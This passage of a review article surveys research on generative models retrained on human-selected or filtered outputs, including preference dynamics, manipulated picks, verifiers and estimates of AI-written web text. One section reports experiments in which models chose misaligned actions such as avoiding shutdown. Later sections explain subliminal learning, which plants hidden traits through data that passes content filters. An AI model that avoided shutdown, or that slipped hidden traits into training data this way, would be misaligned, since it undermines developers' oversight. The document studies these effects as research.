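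When the reward was a classifier's estimate of the probability that an image showed an aeroplane, the output collapsed to aeroplanes within ten rounds, as the theorems predict. The next reward was the classifier's confidence in its answer, whatever the class. This reward is not tied to any class, but the ten classes' shares of the output became more and more unequal because the classifier is more confident about some kinds of picture than others. Three separate runs gave similar results. The same effect made "Strikingly" a more common opening when the journal selected on significance, but here it built up over successive rounds.

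The remaining images did not get worse, and a measure of how many generated images resemble real ones rose. The researchers attribute most of the generated images' growing distance from the real collection to the unequal class proportions. A developer who checked only the quality of individual images would therefore have missed the problem.

In another run, two thirds of the training data was real. The classes stayed about equally common, while the average reward rose at first and then levelled off. This is more stable than the theorem guarantees. If each selected image came from a group of twenty, as seems likely from the numbers, the KL bound applies only when selected images make up less than 5 per cent of the data.

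Something like this loop may already exist. Ferbach and colleagues describe a reward model that was trained on Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, a collection of rated machine-made images, and then used to help select images for another dataset, LAION-Aesthetics. The documentation for Simulacra Aesthetic Captions warns that its raters were mostly from Western, educated, rich countries. If later image generators train on such data, they will increasingly reflect the taste of these raters, who may differ from most users.

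### Two groups with different preferences

Users do not all want the same thing. Falahati and colleagues let each pick follow one of two rewards, r₁ with probability q and r₂ otherwise. At very large K, the weight of a text is

q × exp(r₁)/E[exp(r₁)] + (1 − q) × exp(r₂)/E[exp(r₂)].

The averages in the denominators can prevent either kind of text from disappearing. As the first group's favourite texts become common, E[exp(r₁)] rises, and each of those texts gains less from that group's picks. Meanwhile, the second group's favourites become rare, so E[exp(r₂)] falls and each of them gains more from the second group's picks.

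Falahati and colleagues prove that both groups' favourites can survive without any reference data. The proof requires that the two sets of favourites don't overlap, that the first model already produces both, and that each group likes the other's favourites much less than its own. If that gap is very large, the two sets' shares approach q and 1 − q. All other texts must lose probability in every round.

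Whether the minority's preferred answers survive depends on how strong the preferences are. Suppose 70 per cent of the picks come from people who prefer detailed answers to short ones by 95 to 5, and the rest come from people who prefer short answers by the same margin. At very large K, detailed answers settle at 72 per cent. But if both groups' preferences are only 60 to 40, short answers disappear completely. In this two-way case, short answers survive only if the minority's share of the picks is larger than the rate at which the majority would choose a short answer over a detailed one. That rate is 5 per cent in the first example and 40 per cent in the second.

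A small K is even harder on minorities. A rare text's share can grow at most K-fold in one round, and if the majority never picks it, only the minority's picks contribute to that growth. The minority must therefore make more than 1/K of the picks for the texts it prefers to survive. With two candidates this is impossible, since a minority makes less than half of the picks. With four, if a minority that makes 30 per cent of the picks always prefers short answers, those answers end up as only 12 per cent of the output. The theorem's reassuring result depends on a much larger K than most interfaces offer.

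When two groups prefer different texts, a compromise that both find acceptable can displace both favourites. For example, if two equal groups each choose their own favourite over the other group's 95 per cent of the time, but over the compromise less than about 66 per cent of the time, the compromise's share grows every round until nothing else is left. Falahati and colleagues saw a similar change in a simulation with two clusters of points. Both clusters survived when they were far apart, but below a certain distance the model collapsed to the region between them.

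A repeat of the CIFAR-10 test used groups of users who preferred different classes, and measured the entropy of the class proportions. Entropy is 2.30 when all ten classes are equally common and zero when only one is left. With two equal groups, it ended at 1.10. It ended at 0.79 when the minority made 40 per cent of the picks (q = 0.4), and at only 0.04 when it made 30 per cent (q = 0.3). Two classes split 30 to 70 would have an entropy of 0.61, so in the last case the minority's preferred class had nearly disappeared. The protection was therefore much weaker than in the theorem's ideal case, but the experiment does not show whether the number of options in each choice, the strength of the preferences or errors in training caused the loss.

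With five equally influential groups, each preferring a different class, the entropy was 1.69 and the generated collection resembled the real one more closely than with two groups. Some of that improvement is automatic, because five preferred classes cover more of the original ten than two do.

Falahati and colleagues also ran a text version with GPT-2. Two equal groups had different target lengths, and the reward fell by one point for every word above or below a group's target. Text lengths stayed more varied over the rounds when the targets were further apart. The measure of variety was again entropy, so the lengths did not necessarily form two clusters near the targets.

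When the two kinds of text are very far apart, the limiting mixture is also a weighted Nash bargaining solution, a standard definition of a fair compromise between two parties. It maximises the product of the first group's gain raised to the power q and the second group's gain raised to the power 1 − q. Each group's gain is measured from what it would get if the output consisted entirely of the other group's favourites. But the weights depend on how many picks each group makes, so someone who uses the system a hundred times a day has a hundred times the influence of someone who uses it once a day.

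### Preferences that follow the model

People may come to like what a model shows them. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, describe users' preferences as a list of numbers, one for each feature of a text or image. The reward is high when an output's features match the preferences. After each round, the preferences move a fraction β of the way towards the average features of the new model's output. (This β is a speed of adaptation, unrelated to the KL penalty.)

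When users' preferences are fixed, the reward determines which kind of text wins, but when their preferences shift toward the model's output, the starting point can determine it. Suppose users start with no preference between upbeat and sober text, and the model writes upbeat text 60 per cent of the time. If users fully adopt the model's proportions as their preferences, and choose as sharply as in the researchers' tests, the upbeat share rises to about 80 per cent in the next round at very large K. If the model had started at 40 per cent, the share would have dropped to about 20 per cent, and the same users would have ended up preferring sober text.

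Wei and colleagues prove that, without reference data, any single output can become permanent once the model produces nothing else and users have come to prefer it. Their proof that the loop reaches such a state covers only starting points close to it. For outputs with unrelated features, the proof assumes that one output already makes up more than 87.5 per cent of what the model produces and that users' preferences are already close to that output's features.

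Their experiments started much further away. On CIFAR-10, users who initially preferred aeroplanes drove the share of aeroplanes in the model's output from about 10 per cent to over 95 per cent in 20 rounds, and users who initially preferred cats shifted its output to cats. But β was only 0.01, so after 20 rounds about 82 per cent of the weight was still on the initial preference. The runs therefore mainly show the effect of strong, nearly fixed preferences.

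Raising β to 0.3 slowed the takeover. Early on, the model's output was still varied, so users who adapted quickly lost much of their preference for aeroplanes and picked less selectively. The preference returned only once aeroplanes had become common. Drift can therefore weaken selection while a model's output is varied and strengthen it once one kind of output dominates.

Wei and colleagues prove that, with enough reference data, the model and the preferences always reach the same final state, wherever they start. For the sharpness of choice in their tests, the proof requires picks to make up less than about one ten-billionth of the training data, which they note is a worst-case figure. When picks made up 10 per cent of the data in their experiments, the ten classes stayed nearly equal whether the run started with a preference for aeroplanes or for cats. With 50 per cent picks, aeroplanes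 levelled off at about half of the output.

A developer can also choose reference data to protect particular kinds of output. Wei and colleagues wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to keep at least 8 per cent of the output. When half of the training data was reference data, an even mixture of real pictures, these classes ended at 6 to 8 per cent. When only a third was reference data but nearly all of it came from the four protected classes, they ended at 8 to 11 per cent. Birds, cats, deer and dogs got no reference data. The method guarantees nothing for unprotected classes, so the developer has to know in advance what might disappear.

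They ran the same loop with GPT-2 and AG News, a collection of news texts on world affairs, sports, business, and science and technology. The smallest version of GPT-2 generated 5,000 texts per round, simulated users kept 2,500, and the model trained on those. When users initially preferred sports, over 90 per cent of the output was about sports by the tenth round. A preference for science and technology had a similar effect, and reference data again reduced it.

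### Models that learn from each other

The web contains text from many models, so a company's next model may learn from text that another company's users selected. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, study two models that train on a mixture of real data, their own outputs and each other's outputs. They prove that both models converge if each uses enough real data. The proof assumes that the training loss has a single, well-defined minimum, which is generally not true of neural networks.

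More picks bring a model closer to what its users want when it retrains on its own selected outputs, but they can move it further away when two models train on each other's. Suppose users of a summariser pick summaries that are one point clearer and one point less detailed. A partner model trains on these summaries and writes texts that are two points less clear for every point of detail lost. If the summariser then trains on those texts, it gains one point of clarity from its users' picks and loses two from the partner's texts. It ends up one point less clear, although every user picked clearer summaries.

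Zhang and colleagues give a numerical example of the same reversal with a text model and an image model. But with their numbers, repeated retraining would keep moving the two models away from the stable point where the reversal occurs, so their experiments are better evidence than this example.

One experiment used two image generators. Users of the first preferred warm colours, and users of the second preferred cool ones. The researchers raised the share of images that users had picked in the first model's training data from 50 to 60 per cent. This made the first model's images warmer when no more than 30 per cent of its generated data came from the second model. In a setting with a larger share, it made them less warm, because many of the added images came from the second model and did not match what the first model's users wanted. A developer who collects picked images from the web without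 knowing who picked them could have the same problem.

Zhang and colleagues also trained two copies of a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, one to summarise long articles and the other to paraphrase short texts. In an extreme test, each copy learned only from the other's data. Each copy's score hardly changed on its own task but improved on the other's inputs. Testing a model only on its intended task can therefore miss changes caused by another model's data.

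### Manipulated choices

Some people may pick outputs dishonestly, for example because a rival company pays them to. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, model this by letting a fraction of the picks follow a false reward instead of the true one, which reflects what real users like. The average true reward is still certain to rise if the exponentials of the two rewards have positive covariance across the model's outputs, as they do when the manipulators tend to favour what real users like. If the covariance is negative, the average true reward may rise or fall.

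A few determined manipulators can outweigh many users with mild preferences. In the wording example with K = 2, honest picks add 0.2p(1 − p) to the share of the preferred wording, while manipulators who always choose the other wording subtract p(1 − p). The preferred wording's share therefore falls when manipulators make more than one sixth of the picks.

Careless picks do much less damage. If a fifth of all picks are reversed at random, a preference of 60 to 40 appears as 56 to 44 in the picks, and the loop moves in the same direction but more slowly.

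Wei and Zhang found a similar difference in tests on CIFAR-10. Their simulated users ranked the ten classes in a fixed order, and a reward model trained on comparisons guided the selection. With unaltered comparisons, the average reward rose from round to round. When the researchers reversed a random fifth of the comparisons, the image model still often produced the favourite classes, but the reward fluctuated and results varied between runs. When they instead picked the fifth to do the most damage, the reward fell steadily and the image model mostly produced the classes that users liked least.

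Image quality stayed about the same, so measuring it would not have revealed the manipulation. Adding real data brought the class proportions closer to those of the real collection, but not closer to what users preferred. This is to be expected, because reference data pulls a model back towards the data's own proportions whether or not the picks were manipulated.

### What survives without the assumptions

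The theorems about a single loop assume exact learning. With limited data, even a text that users favour can disappear by chance. Suppose users make 2,500 picks per round at very large K, and they prefer a rare wording to the common one by 60 to 40. If the rare wording starts with a share of one in 2,500, about 1.5 of the first round's picks will contain it on average, but there is a 22 per cent chance that none will. If each model copies the frequencies in the users' picks, the wording has about a 42 per cent chance of eventually disappearing. The loop still concentrates on outputs that users like, but not necessarily on the best ones the first model could produce.

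Learning errors can also defeat the protection from reference data. In Wei and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment, nine tenths of the training data was real news split evenly among four topics, so world news should have kept at least 22.5 per cent of the output. It ended at 12 per cent. Raising the share of world news in the reference data to about 44 per cent should have guaranteed it 40 per cent of the output, but it reached only 14 per cent. Even without any selection, GPT-2 trained on balanced news did not produce balanced news. More reference data still reduced the takeover by the favoured topic, but world news did not keep its guaranteed share. The model was very small and trained only briefly, and larger models may come closer to the guarantee.

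The theory also assumes that each new model has unlimited capacity, so it can represent any distribution of picks, and that training changes only the proportions of existing outputs. A real model also generalises. After training on many clear explanations, it may write explanations that the first model would almost never have produced, so the highest reward could rise from round to round. Mistakes can spread in the same way. In one of Wei and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the images became blurrier with each round, and the share of aeroplanes reached only about 59 per cent by the tenth round.

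The prediction that one kind of output takes over completely depends most on the reward staying the same. People can get tired of a wording they once liked, as seems to have happened with "delve". If the rarer wording started at 10 per cent, and people's preference for it faded as it became more common and vanished at 30 per cent, its share would rise to 30 per cent and stop. One round of selection still favours whatever the selectors like at the time, but to predict the result after many rounds, a researcher would have to measure how their preferences change.

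Finally, a round in the theory does not correspond to a generation of models. A writer who chooses among drafts of every paragraph selects many times before publishing, and one preference training run can have as strong an effect as ten rounds of picking. But the next model usually starts with pretraining on a new corpus, which also contains years of older pages, text by people and text from other companies' models. This other material acts somewhat like reference data. Even if a third of new websites contain AI text, as Dolezal and colleagues estimated for mid-2025, selected outputs of the latest model are probably a much smaller share of most web corpora. Their influence on the next model is then closer to that in the top row of the reference-data table than to that in the bottom row, unless developers deliberately train on large amounts of selected model output.

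## Experiments that train language models on selected text

When each language model trains on the previous one's output, the models change even without selection, because each one makes errors that the next one learns. In theory, exact learning would prevent this change. An experiment on selected text therefore needs a comparison model trained on an equal amount of unselected text.

### Retraining without selection

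Shumailov and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment without selection. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia text, then fine-tuned each later model only on the output of the one before. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, perplexity (e raised to the loss) on real text rose and then levelled off at 12.5 to 50 per cent above the first model's. Later models also produced text that the first model would never have written.

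Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) kept the old data and added each model's output to it. Error then stopped growing, and other researchers later proved similar results for simple models. The reason is easiest to see if each model learns only one number, such as average sentence length, from a batch of texts. If every round replaces the batch, the errors of successive rounds add up, and after 20 rounds the variance of the estimate is 20 times what it was after one. If every round adds a batch, the newest batch is 1/t of the data in round t, so only 1/t of its error carries into the estimate. The variance is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … times its value after one round. This comes to 1.6 after 20 rounds, when human text is only a twentieth of the data, and never exceeds 1.65.

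The web accumulates text in roughly this way, since new pages do not delete old ones. But developers usually train on a sample of that text. Schaeffer and colleagues report that error seemed to stabilise in that case too, although nobody had proved that it must. They expect models trained on the web to avoid runaway error but lose some rare content, and they say it is unclear how much or how quickly.

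Later work has focused on which data sources prevent collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from one another. In these networks, a model collapses if its data can be traced back to a model with no stable source. A model can train entirely on generated text without collapsing if the model that generated it learned only from stable sources. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable when models train exclusively on synthetic data. The two claims are compatible if "exclusively" means that no round of training includes any real data.

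The definition of model collapse remains unsettled. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that average error over many imagined runs is a poor guide, because a developer can afford only one run. It proposes defining collapse as a single run being almost certain to end up at least some fixed distance from the truth, however much data each round uses. Under a definition like this, a chain of models can collapse even if nobody selects some texts over others.

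### What kind of human text limits the losses

In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) examined how the human text in a training loop affects losses in the quality and variety of model output. In each of the 20 generations in a chain, they fine-tuned a fresh base model, drawn from four with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, on texts from a growing pool. They then added 4,000 texts to the pool, some written by the model and the rest by people. They used a larger language model to grade the quality of the output and embeddings to measure how much its meaning varied.

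With human text from a large collection of tweets, almost nothing changed when the model wrote a sixteenth of each addition. Quality and variety fell more at an eighth and a quarter, and the losses levelled off from a half upwards. These thresholds don't hold for other text. Quality and variety also fell with one Reddit collection, but fell little with another Reddit collection and a set of tweets by US senators. With Wikipedia paragraphs, the largest drops came when the model wrote an intermediate share.

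To find out why, the researchers extracted 200 clusters of similar texts from each of four collections. They ran two chains on each of the 800 clusters, one with a machine share of an eighth and the other with a quarter, and compared the losses in these 1,600 chains with six properties of the human text. Losses tended to be smaller for higher-quality text and larger for text with more varied wording. The association with varied wording was the most consistent result, significant in 11 of 18 regressions, possibly because varied wording includes more rare words, which a small sample can easily miss.

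These are correlations between clusters, and no chain included a selection step. A filter that kept only high-quality text would probably also change the text's length and wording, which were related to the losses too. To test a filter, researchers would have to start from a single pool and give some chains the texts the filter kept and others a random sample of the same size.

Kovač and colleagues also ran 200 chains on mixtures of tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs. Of 21 significant associations, 18 were within a domain, such as between the quality of human tweets and the quality of generated ones. The other three were among 72 possible associations between domains, where chance alone would produce three or four at the usual 5 per cent cutoff. However, the researchers used a separate instruction to request each type of text, which made it easy to keep the domains apart. The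 domain may be less obvious on ordinary web pages.

Their last experiment shows that selection can't be reliably inferred from its apparent results. They trained chains on senators' tweets with different proportions of left-wing and right-wing text. Over the generations, tweets at both extremes became rarer and neutral ones more common, much as if a moderator had been deleting the extreme ones. Moderately left-wing collections moved further left on average, and moderately right-wing ones ended up on the left. Nobody was choosing among the tweets, so the models' own tendencies must have produced these changes.

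### Keeping only correct answers

A selector with access to the correct answers can remove errors before the next model learns them. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) on the task of computing the eigenvalues of small matrices, where a program can check every answer. They trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, on 200,000 solved examples. Its answers were within 1 per cent of the correct values for 20.2 per cent of new matrices.

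For 60.4 per cent of the matrices, at least one of the model's 50 candidate answers was that accurate. The candidate to which the model gave the highest probability was that accurate for only 19.2 per cent, so the model often produced a good answer without ranking it first.

Feng and colleagues then trained new models from scratch on generated answers. A model trained on 10 million unchecked answers, 50 times as many examples as the generator had learned from, still performed worse than the generator. Keeping only accurate answers nearly doubled accuracy. Imperfect checking also helped, and with 10 million examples the new model outperformed the generator once the verifier rejected a little under half of the inaccurate answers. Given the generator's accuracy, about two thirds of the answers that passed such a verifier would still have been inaccurate, though many may have been only slightly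 wrong.

Their theory uses the same kind of weights as any other selection. Let p be the share of generated answers that are wrong, φ the chance that the verifier keeps a right answer, and ψ the chance that it keeps a wrong one. After selection, right and wrong answers stand in the ratio (1 − p)φ to pψ, so right answers are in the majority when

p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ).

Feng and colleagues prove that a simple classifier with two possible labels and unlimited data reaches 100 per cent accuracy when the share of wrong labels is below this threshold, and zero accuracy when it is above. For example, if 60 per cent of the labels are wrong and the verifier keeps every right label and half of the wrong ones, the threshold is 67 per cent. The classifier then learns the task perfectly because it always outputs the label it considers more likely, even though 43 per cent of the labels that pass are still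 wrong. A language model that learned those label frequencies exactly and sampled from them would be wrong 43 per cent of the time.

In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on an eighth of 307,000 news articles with human summaries. The model then summarised all the articles, and the researchers trained new models on selected summaries. The most successful selector kept the summaries that shared the most words with the human ones. Training on the best eighth by this measure gave better results than training on all the human summaries. However, this selector can only be used when every article already has a human summary.

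The other selectors had no access to the human summaries. One kept the summaries to which Llama 2 itself gave the highest probability, and the model trained on them did better than the generator. Another used Llama 3, which writes better summaries than Llama 2, but its choices worked about as well as random ones, so a model that writes good summaries is not necessarily good at judging another model's. Llama 2 may have succeeded without recognising its own best summaries. Feng and colleagues point out that it was also choosing among articles, many of them new to it, and may have favoured those that were easy to learn from.

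### How a verifier differs from a preference

An accurate verifier gives every correct answer the same weight. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in a short form 40 per cent of the time, correctly in a long form 20 per cent of the time, and wrongly otherwise. After the verifier removes the wrong answers, short answers still outnumber long ones two to one. A second round changes nothing, because every answer now passes. If readers who prefer long answers made the selection instead, they would change the proportions in every round, and some might choose a long wrong answer over a short right one.

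Even a perfect verifier can change which questions the next model trains on. If a model solves 80 per cent of easy problems and 10 per cent of hard ones, and tries 1,000 of each, the verified data contain 800 easy solutions and 100 hard ones. Easy problems make up 50 per cent of the attempts but 89 per cent of the verified data. A developer can keep equal numbers of solutions to easy and hard problems, but problems that the model never solves will still be missing.

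Most verifiers outside mathematics and programming make mistakes, and more data does not correct mistakes that are consistently biased in one direction. In a simulation by Feng and colleagues, a weak verifier gave the best results with about 10,000 selected examples and worse results with more. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) studies repeated retraining with biased verifiers, using linear regression as a simple model. Filtering reduces random error but adds the verifier's bias, so it improves the next model only when the reduction in random error outweighs the added bias. Over many rounds, a consistent bias acts like a preference because it favours the same wrong answers each time.

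Developers also filter generated text by general quality, which no program can check exactly. In *Recycling the Web*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) had a 70-billion-parameter model rewrite web pages and kept the tenth that a quality classifier scored highest. They trained models with 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters and measured average performance on 22 tasks, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 42.0 when trained on the best tenth of the original pages, and 44.5 when they added an equal amount of filtered rewrites. Doubling the supply of original pages instead raised the score only to 42.5.

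At a billion parameters, models trained only on rewrites scored 27.0, against 28.9 for those trained on the best original pages, so the gain from the mixture depended on keeping human text. About 82 per cent of the added rewrites came from pages that the filter would have rejected, so rewriting brought back some of what selection had removed. The experiment covers only one round, with a rewriting model at least ten times the size of the models trained on its output, so it does not show what would happen if each new model rewrote pages for the next.

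### Filtering or labelling text by reward

A developer can also use a reward to score human text before pretraining. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) compared several ways to do this. Their models had 124 million parameters, very small even in 2023, and trained on 3.32 billion tokens. The rewards penalised toxic language, personal information such as email addresses, or breaches of a style guide for Python code.

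Filtering removed the documents with the lowest average reward, and the model trained on the rest several times to keep the total number of tokens the same. The main alternative kept all the documents and put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line of code, depending on its reward. To generate text, the researchers had the model continue from the "good" marker.

If a model learned its training text exactly, labelling and filtering would give the same output when they used the same cutoff on the same units of text, since the distribution of text after a "good" marker is the distribution of good text. In practice, labelling also lets the model learn grammar and facts from the bad sentences. Output from the model trained with labels had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary training. Filtering was also among the best methods at reducing unwanted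 content, and was the best for code style. But for personal information and code, it moved the model further from the much more capable reference models than any other method did. On one test of writing working programs, filtering was the only method to match ordinary training.

Weighting each sentence by its exponentiated reward, the closest of these methods to the theory's exponential reweighting, barely reduced unwanted content and made the models noticeably less capable. Labelling slightly reduced the variety of words in the output, and filtering reduced it even less, but neither caused anything close to a collapse.

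The model also did worse when the labelled stage of training was shorter. For personal information, it scored 0.0013 with labels throughout pretraining and 0.0018 with labels only in the second half (lower is better). This suggests that selecting text early can be more effective than correcting a model afterwards, though that may not hold for models thousands of times larger with far more elaborate later training.

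### Removing or adding text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, selected text by topic at a much larger scale to test whether a model behaves worse because its corpus contains many stories and warnings about AI behaving badly. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. For one model, they used a list of terms to flag text about AI, as well as negative portrayals of other non-human intelligences. They replaced the flagged text, about 9 per cent of the total, with more of the remaining text.

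The researchers trained two further models on the unfiltered corpus plus machine-written documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the training text. One set of documents described AI systems that deceived people or sought power, and the other described systems that faced the same choices and behaved well. The researchers then gave each model scenarios in which an AI assistant had to choose between two actions, such as accepting or avoiding a shutdown. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action, meaning the one that went against what its developers intended. The added documents covered situations from the main questions but not from the held-out ones.

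| Training text | Main questions | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Only the filtered model tests selection, because the added documents are new text. Removing discussion of AI lowered the rate by 14 percentage points on the main questions and 18 on the held-out ones. When a filter removes nearly everything on a topic, the model has almost no evidence of what usually follows in that context, so it has to generalise from other subjects, perhaps from how human assistants behave. In this experiment, generalising from other subjects gave better answers than learning from the web's descriptions of AI. Adding good examples improved the answers much more and did not require removing any text.

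The differences between models partly persisted after later training. After identical supervised training and DPO, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time and the model with good examples 9 per cent. The model trained on text about misbehaving AI now did better than the unfiltered one, so a model's behaviour straight after pretraining does not reliably predict its final behaviour. Tice and colleagues suggest that learning about bad behaviour early may make it easier for later training to suppress.

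Pretraining is expensive, so each version was run only once, and some of the smaller differences could be chance. Choosing between two written options is also very different from carrying out a long task with real tools. Adding the good examples lowered average scores on seven tests of ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

### Traits that survive a content filter

People who filter training text by topic assume that a model learns about a subject only from text that mentions it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found an exception, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except such numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a "student"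 model on the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats, and ask for its favourite animal. The student says "cat" much more often than it did before fine-tuning.

The effect was strongest when teacher and student started as the same model, and Cloud and colleagues saw none between models with different starting parameters. Their mathematical explanation is that the love of cats shifts the teacher's parameters slightly, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student with the same starting parameters can imitate those numbers by making a similar shift, which also gives it the love of cats. In a model with other starting parameters, the change that reproduces the numbers may have nothing to do with cats. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gives a related account, in which the student learns to add one particular direction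 to its internal activity.

Researchers have since disputed how general the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's parameters instead of using LoRA, which trains only a small added set. It also largely disappeared when the system prompt differed between training and testing. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did find the effect when they trained all the parameters of a much smaller model. They also found it between models that differed in starting parameters, training data, size or architecture.

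The teacher and student therefore don't need to share a starting model, but the effect is much more common and larger when they do. Tang and colleagues counted the runs in which a student showed a stronger preference for the target animal than every control model. When teacher and student were copies of the same small Pythia model, this happened in 97 per cent of runs, and in those runs the animal's probability typically rose by 35 percentage points. When both the starting parameters and the order of the training data differed, it happened in 19 per cent of runs, with a typical rise of 0.8 points. Many of the strongest results between different Pythia models also came after training so long that it worsened the students' general language ability.

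Lists of numbers are an extreme case. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can pass between different models when the prompts cover a broad range of subjects. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), a teacher model with a strong preference for a particular animal faithfully paraphrased ordinary text. Training a student model on the paraphrases raised its preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points, and the preference passed on even when the text expressed dislike of the animal.

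A content filter fails here because it checks each text separately, while the trait can lie in how often numbers appear across many texts. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same frequencies but no meaningful order. This kept 40 to 92 per cent of the effect in Pythia models but only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo models, so the order must have mattered more in OLMo. A filter that accepts every well-formed list gives them all the same weight, so the remaining lists keep the teacher's proportions.

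When OpenAI removed words like "goblin" from its training data, it removed the visible sign of a habit, but other traces of that habit could remain in text that never mentions goblins. For developers who train a new model on an older one's output, knowing which model wrote a text may therefore be as important as checking what it says. Using text from an unrelated model should usually weaken the effect, but Tang and colleagues' results mean that developers cannot rely on this.

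### Creating a trait by selection alone

Choosing among existing texts can also give a model a trait that none of them displays. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, start from an ordinary preference dataset, in which each item has a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. They use a language model to calculate how much an instruction s, such as "You really love owls", changes the log-probability of a response r to a prompt p:

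log Pr(r | s, p) − log Pr(r | p).

An item's score is this quantity for the preferred response minus the same quantity for the rejected one. They keep the highest-scoring items and train another model on them, without the instruction. The trained model behaves as if it had received the instruction. When the selection used an instruction to answer in Spanish, the trained model answered in Spanish, although the dataset contained no Spanish. The same selected items had this effect on models from different families, which number lists do much less reliably.

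Most of the selected items have nothing to do with owls or Spanish, but each is slightly more probable under the instruction than without it. Suppose 10,000 independent responses are each 1 per cent more probable under the instruction. A reader would see nothing unusual in any one of them, but together they are 1.01 to the power of 10,000, or about 10⁴³, times as probable. Aden-Ali and colleagues explain the effect on training in a similar way, representing every example and instruction as a list of numbers, so that many small shifts in the same direction add up to a large one.

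The source text can be ordinary. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) applies the method to four existing datasets, including Stack Exchange answers and SHP, a collection of preferences derived from Reddit votes. Although selection cannot add new sentences, a model trained on the selected ones can write sentences that are nothing like them.

In all these experiments, researchers selected the text deliberately. An ordinary quality classifier has no instruction about owls, but if a language model graded its training examples, the classifier might also favour text that the language model is slightly more likely to write. Researchers could test this by training one model on the pages that such a classifier keeps and another on a random sample matched for topic and length, then asking both about subjects that appear in neither set.

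## Measured changes in the text of the web and of journals

Outside experiments, who writes the text and how it is selected change at the same time, and researchers see only the resulting text. Researchers can estimate how many pages AI has written, or count the words and punctuation marks that chatbots overuse, and then consider what could have caused those numbers.

### How much of the web AI has written

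For Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) took 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots made between January 2021 and July 2026. They scored each page with the detector Open Pangram, on a scale from 0 (human text) to 1 (AI text), and treated a score of at least 0.2 as a sign of AI authorship. In the July 2026 snapshot, 10 per cent of the pages met this threshold.

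Many pages in any snapshot are older than ChatGPT. Among pages published after its release on 30 November 2022, the share was 35 per cent. That figure is less reliable because only 10 to 15 per cent of pages have a publication date in their code, so it is based on 1,500 pages at most. Pew Research Center acknowledges that dated pages are not a random sample of the web.

In the first half of 2026, the detector flagged 9.35 per cent of .com pages, 1.03 per cent of .edu pages and 0.76 per cent of .gov pages as AI text. But it had also flagged roughly 1 per cent of pages from before ChatGPT, almost certainly by mistake. Errors at that rate could account for all five of the .gov pages flagged, out of 669, so these data don't show whether government sites contain any AI text.

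Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ran the same detector on 5.1 million pages, corrected for its errors, and got much higher figures. They estimate that 24 per cent of pages in all languages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. Kinds of site still differed, and the share was 29.5 per cent for .com, 6.1 per cent for .edu and 5.8 per cent for .gov.

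The marketing agency Graphite found that the AI-written share of new English-language articles and list pieces had stayed near 50 per cent since early 2025, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online*. The AI-written share of the whole web could still be rising. If, for example, half of new pages are AI-written but only a tenth of existing pages are, each month's new pages raise the overall share.

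| Source | Pages counted | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages only in English, August 2026 | 32.8% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly published English websites, mid-2025 | about 35% |
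| Graphite, reported by Axios | New English articles and lists, since early 2025 | about 50% |

Selection could affect all of these figures. If AI writes half of one year's new pages, and half of those pages and a fifth of the human ones disappear by the next year, AI pages make up 38 per cent of what remains. Similarly, universities may have less AI text on their sites because their staff generate less of it or because their editors reject more of it.

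Pages on well-linked sites are also less likely to contain AI text. Visokay and colleagues ranked domains by how many well-linked domains link to them, and found AI text on 11.6 per cent of pages in the highest-ranked group and 27.5 per cent in the lowest. A corpus builder who favoured well-linked sites would therefore collect less AI text, even without running a detector.

### How detector errors change the estimate

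A detector misses some AI pages and flags some human ones. If we know both rates, we can correct the flagged share with a standard formula:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

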